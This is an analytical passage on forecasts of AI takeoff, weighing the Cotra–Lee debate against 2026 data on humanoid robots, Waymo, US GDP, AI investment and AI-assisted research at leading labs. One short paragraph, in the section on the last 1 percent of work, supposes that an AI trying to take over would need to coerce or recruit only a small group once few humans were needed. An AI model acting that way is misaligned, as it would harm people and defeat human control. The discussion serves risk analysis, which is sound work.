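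Output of humanoid robots has recently doubled nearly twice a year. Makers shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, reported by GDN Online. The firm expects about 60,000 for the whole year, the starting point in the second row, but only 500,000 in 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts a similar number, just over 510,000 in 2030, or about one doubling a year. If that pace continued, output would reach 100 million a year around 2038, slightly too late for Cotra's 10 years but decades before Lee's median.

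These forecasts are shaky because most current buyers don't want the robots for ordinary labour. Denain and Rivière wrote in April 2026 that most humanoids could do little useful work and that customers mainly bought them for research or marketing. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* puts more than 60 percent of shipments under entertainment, performance, research and data production. By contrast, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts over 70 percent under industrial and commercial uses. The two may put some of the same robots in different categories, since a robot that a company hires to dance at a trade fair could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

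Prices can fall quickly once Chinese manufacturers compete. They have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent on four-legged robots, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600. But a cheap robot is little use if it breaks after a week, and shipment figures don't measure durability.

AI 2027 assumes that by 2027 companies such as Tesla will have made large fleets of robots, which supply data for training better ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla and its American rival Figure AI each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, while the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000. An American build-out of robots in 2028 might therefore start with far less experience than the scenario assumes, though Chinese success would strengthen the motive to race.

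### Delivery robots and robotaxis

Lee's scepticism comes partly from a prediction he got wrong. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, though he suspects a mixture of repairs, unreliability and low profits. Collier suggested that the incentive to automate a chip factory would be much stronger, and Cotra expects heavy demand for AI chips to push companies into doing it.

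Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is a better test, because plenty of people want its service and its cars drive themselves. Lee expects it will still take years to replace most taxis. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling every six or seven months. Since then the official figure has hardly moved. FutureSearch notes that a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" in November, although the cars were driving about 50 percent more miles each week than in the spring.

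Waymo's fleet is still small. Sherwood News' *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* put it at more than 3,000 cars in December 2025. In September, Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) reproduced Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, which add up to just over 3,600. American plants build that many ordinary cars in about three hours, so a shortage of car factories is not limiting Waymo.

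Official data from California suggest what limits the spread of Waymo's driverless cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that rides in September were up 50 percent on a year earlier. But Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months before the end of July, and it had to wait until August for approval to expand across much of the state. Nearly half the miles its cars drove between July and September carried no passenger, and remote staff had to help a car about four times for every 100 rides. All this costs money. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

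Waymo's tenfold growth in rides supports Cotra's view that machines can spread quickly once their software is good enough, but its delays since March are the kind Lee warned about. Neither period tests Kokotajlo's prediction, because human managers ran the company and no government treated robotaxis as a matter of national survival.

### The last 1 percent of the work

Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines to humanoids. A robot bolted to the factory floor is cheaper and more durable than one that walks, and a person can carry parts to it. Machines might then do 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a human doing the rest. People would still have to climb telephone poles, thread cables through crawl spaces and fix whatever went wrong at a mine in Chile. These jobs are so scattered that a few thousand people in one place could not do them all.

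Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will take over most of the remaining physical tasks together, by analogy with software. Programmers once automated chess and arithmetic separately, but later AI learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time because companies trained it on a very broad range of material. The analogy is imperfect because the internet already contained an enormous amount of text, while somebody has to collect most of the data on physical tasks.

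Even if Lee is right, and machines still need humans for the last 1 percent of the work, production could grow rapidly before machines become self-sufficient. If machines did 99 percent of the work, the same number of people could support up to 100 times as much production. Lee himself describes something similar, in which companies hire humans for the remaining tasks while expanding the whole system.

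The number of people AI relies on still affects how dangerous it is. Cotra guesses that this number is now in the tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take over would need to coerce or recruit only a small group.

### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Some work is hard to automate because nobody has written down how to do it. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take everyone else decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings prevent a problem on a particular machine.

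Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge beforehand, because automating those workers would be profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar work from textbooks and by trial and error, so it could do a new task badly at first and then improve. Lee questioned whether automation would make a chip factory run much faster or just save some salaries. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from building more factories, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, cannot expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but said he didn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

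Cotra's argument is stronger than Lee's when applied to AI 2027. Lee's thought experiment removes all the workers at once, but in the scenario AI watches them on the job through cameras for months. It could learn many of the settings by watching the workers or asking them. Collier raised a harder problem: chip factories rely on thousands of suppliers, and companies have less reason to train AI on each supplier's work. Cotra again pointed to general-purpose robots.

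### What would change their minds

Both debaters named things to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to see how quickly robotic hands improve and the number of humanoid robots that factories make. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to self-sufficiency to take longer. She would also like somebody to map the whole process of making and powering AI, count the humans it needs, and track how fast that number falls.

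Lee would move towards Cotra's view if humanoids became cheaper, more capable and easier to repair faster than he expects. He said that a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". Rapid progress in robotics with very few humanoids would suggest to him that people were still essential. Cotra would also count specialised machines as progress, as long as they took over more of the work. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026. Lee had that kind of rise in mind, but he was imagining cheap, reliable robots that did useful work, and most buyers still wanted humanoids for performances or research.

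## What growth, adoption and AI research speed show so far

At the end of 2025, Lee (2025), in *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, gave a 90 percent chance that inflation-adjusted US GDP would grow by no more than 3.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. He was responding to AI 2027, in which GDP is "ballooning" by the end of 2027. One of its authors had suggested that growth might eventually reach 50 percent a year. Lee acknowledged that the scenario makes no specific growth forecast for 2026, but reasoned that if a takeoff that large were about to begin, growth should already be above average by the end of that year.

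### Economic growth in 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at 4.3 percent. This is an annualised rate, which shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Output rose 1.1 percent in the quarter itself, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). Lee's forecast covered the change over four quarters, and of the other three, two were ordinary and one was very weak, so the 4.3 percent figure does not by itself show that his forecast was wrong.

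| Quarter | Annualised growth, percent |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.5 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.3 |

The first figure is the revised one in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), and the next two come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026). The four rates imply that output grew about 2.3 percent over the year, so Lee was right by a wide margin. For him to be wrong, the third quarter's annualised rate would have had to exceed 9 percent.

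His success is little evidence for or against AI 2027, though, because the scenario's boom comes a year later. Lee's forecast was also safe. By his own account, annual growth had passed 3.5 percent only once in the previous decade, during the recovery from Covid. A forecaster could have made the same prediction from that record without considering AI.

AI did affect the 2026 figures, but mainly through companies' spending on it. Brown links the upward revision of third-quarter growth, from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, partly to the construction of AI infrastructure and investment in software. IANS explains that much of the software revision came from new price data, which changed the estimate of how much software the same dollars had bought. GDP counts only what a country produces, so a data centre full of imported chips adds less than its price suggests. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*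 (2026), written before the revision, describes AI investment as a big contributor whose net effect was more modest because so much of the equipment was imported. Lee had expected data-centre construction to add a fraction of 1 percent to growth.

The strong quarter's growth may not last either. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

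### Where Lee was too cautious

Lee did less well on the AI industry, where he correctly expected investment to rise but greatly underestimated how much. He gave a 75 percent chance that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle would together spend more than $500 billion on capital investment in 2026. They had spent $241 billion in 2024 and were on course for more than $400 billion in 2025, and he expected growth to slow. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta alone announced plans to spend a total of $490 billion to $520 billion.

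He also gave an 80 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach their revenue goals for the year, $30 billion for OpenAI and $15 billion for Anthropic. Those goals required OpenAI to more than double its revenue and Anthropic to triple its own. By April, Anthropic was reporting revenue at an annual rate of more than $30 billion, twice its goal. OpenAI's result will not be known until the year is over.

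These errors matter because AI 2027 depends on companies being able to pay for enormous data centres before takeoff begins, and so far investors and customers have supplied the money. They also show that businesses can adopt a useful new product quickly when it needs no factory. But the two revenue goals together equal about 0.15 percent of a $30 trillion economy, so even very fast growth at AI companies can be hard to see in GDP.

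### Why adoption takes time

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1 to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Most economists' forecasts are near the bottom of that range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey that ended in February 2026. The economists surveyed expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 but growth to stay close to its historical trend. They gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance.

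In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain how both could be true. They separate inventing AI methods from building useful products and from diffusion, the spread of those products through firms and households. Even if invention speeds up, the other stages move only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took decades to get much out of electricity because owners first had to rearrange buildings and jobs designed around a central steam engine. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it.

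The economist Charles Jones has modeled a related idea. In the "weak links" model he published with Christopher Tonetti in 2026, an economy's tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest. The simplest case works like Amdahl's law. If AI made tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs practically free, output would rise to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. With software at 2 percent of costs, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If the free tasks accounted for half of all costs, output would double.

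Jones and Tonetti fitted their fuller model to the history of automation. Growth accelerates in the model, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. This supports Lee if future automation resembles past automation, but the AI 2027 team denies that it will. The result of the same formula has no upper limit as *s* approaches 1, and AI 2027 assumes that AI and robots will eventually do nearly everything. The model shows how much output depends on the last few tasks, but it cannot show how long machines will take to learn them.

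The AI 2027 team's main answer is that takeoff happens inside AI companies and doesn't have to wait for other firms to adopt AI. But AI companies could still face bottlenecks of their own. Programmers are among the keenest users of AI, yet their output of finished products has not grown as much as their output of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not keep up with the extra activity either.

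Amdahl's law allows a rough comparison with AI 2027. If the 180 percent means that coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30 percent rise in releases implies that coding had been a little over a third of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding 100 times faster would speed up AI research fivefold, which implies a share of about 80 percent by the same rough calculation. If coding were that large a part of making software, releases would have roughly doubled.

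The comparison is unfair to them in one respect. They expect fast coding to save computing power as well as time, and most software firms have no large experiments to run. More code also doesn't necessarily mean faster coding, because a programmer with an AI may write longer programs. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the amount of code AI writes as a measure of progress.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

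AI 2027 predicts that the speed-up will appear first in AI research, so research speed is a better test of the forecast than GDP. In its scenario, the research multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027. Since half of ordinary progress comes from extra computing power, which the multiplier leaves unchanged, AI as a whole would improve 1.25 times as fast as before, and then twice as fast.

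Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the rise continued at this pace for another year, few research tasks would be left for people to lead.

The 26 percent figure is a share of the work, so it doesn't directly show how much faster research went. If that share had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that humans lead. It could be smaller if people spend much of the time they save checking Claude's work, or if experiments still have to wait for chips.

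Google DeepMind looked at AI research speed more directly and found no significant acceleration, Decrypt reported in October (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and a larger effort by the organisation.

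This is the best evidence so far for Lee's side, because it comes from inside a leading laboratory, where neither permits nor slow customers can explain the result. It is stronger evidence against a multiplier of 3 than against one of 1.5, because a company would surely notice if its progress had doubled but could easily miss an improvement of a quarter when progress varies between model releases.

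A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, sounded much more enthusiastic, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be contributing a great deal while progress stays steady if new improvements are also becoming harder to find. Things may also have changed in the autumn. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, especially when the speaker has products to promote.

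### How the authors have changed their forecasts

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, the AI 2027 team found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 percent of the speed in its story. Most of the story's descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule.

If everything after April 2025 happened at 65 percent of the story's speed, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence in the spring of 2029 instead of December 2027. That would be a modest delay for such an extreme forecast. But applying the same slowdown throughout assumes that the later steps are as achievable as the early ones. The grades for 2025 don't test this, because the events Lee finds implausible were not due by then.

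The team had already made a real concession to the sceptics in December 2025, when its new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the team now expected less help from AI before that point. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since tried to measure these early gains, which matter because small gains at that stage delay everything that follows.

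In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could take over all of a company's coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partway back toward the story's timeline. On that forecast the fastest stage would begin more than a year later than in the story, so ordinary economic growth throughout 2027 would not be evidence against his forecast either.
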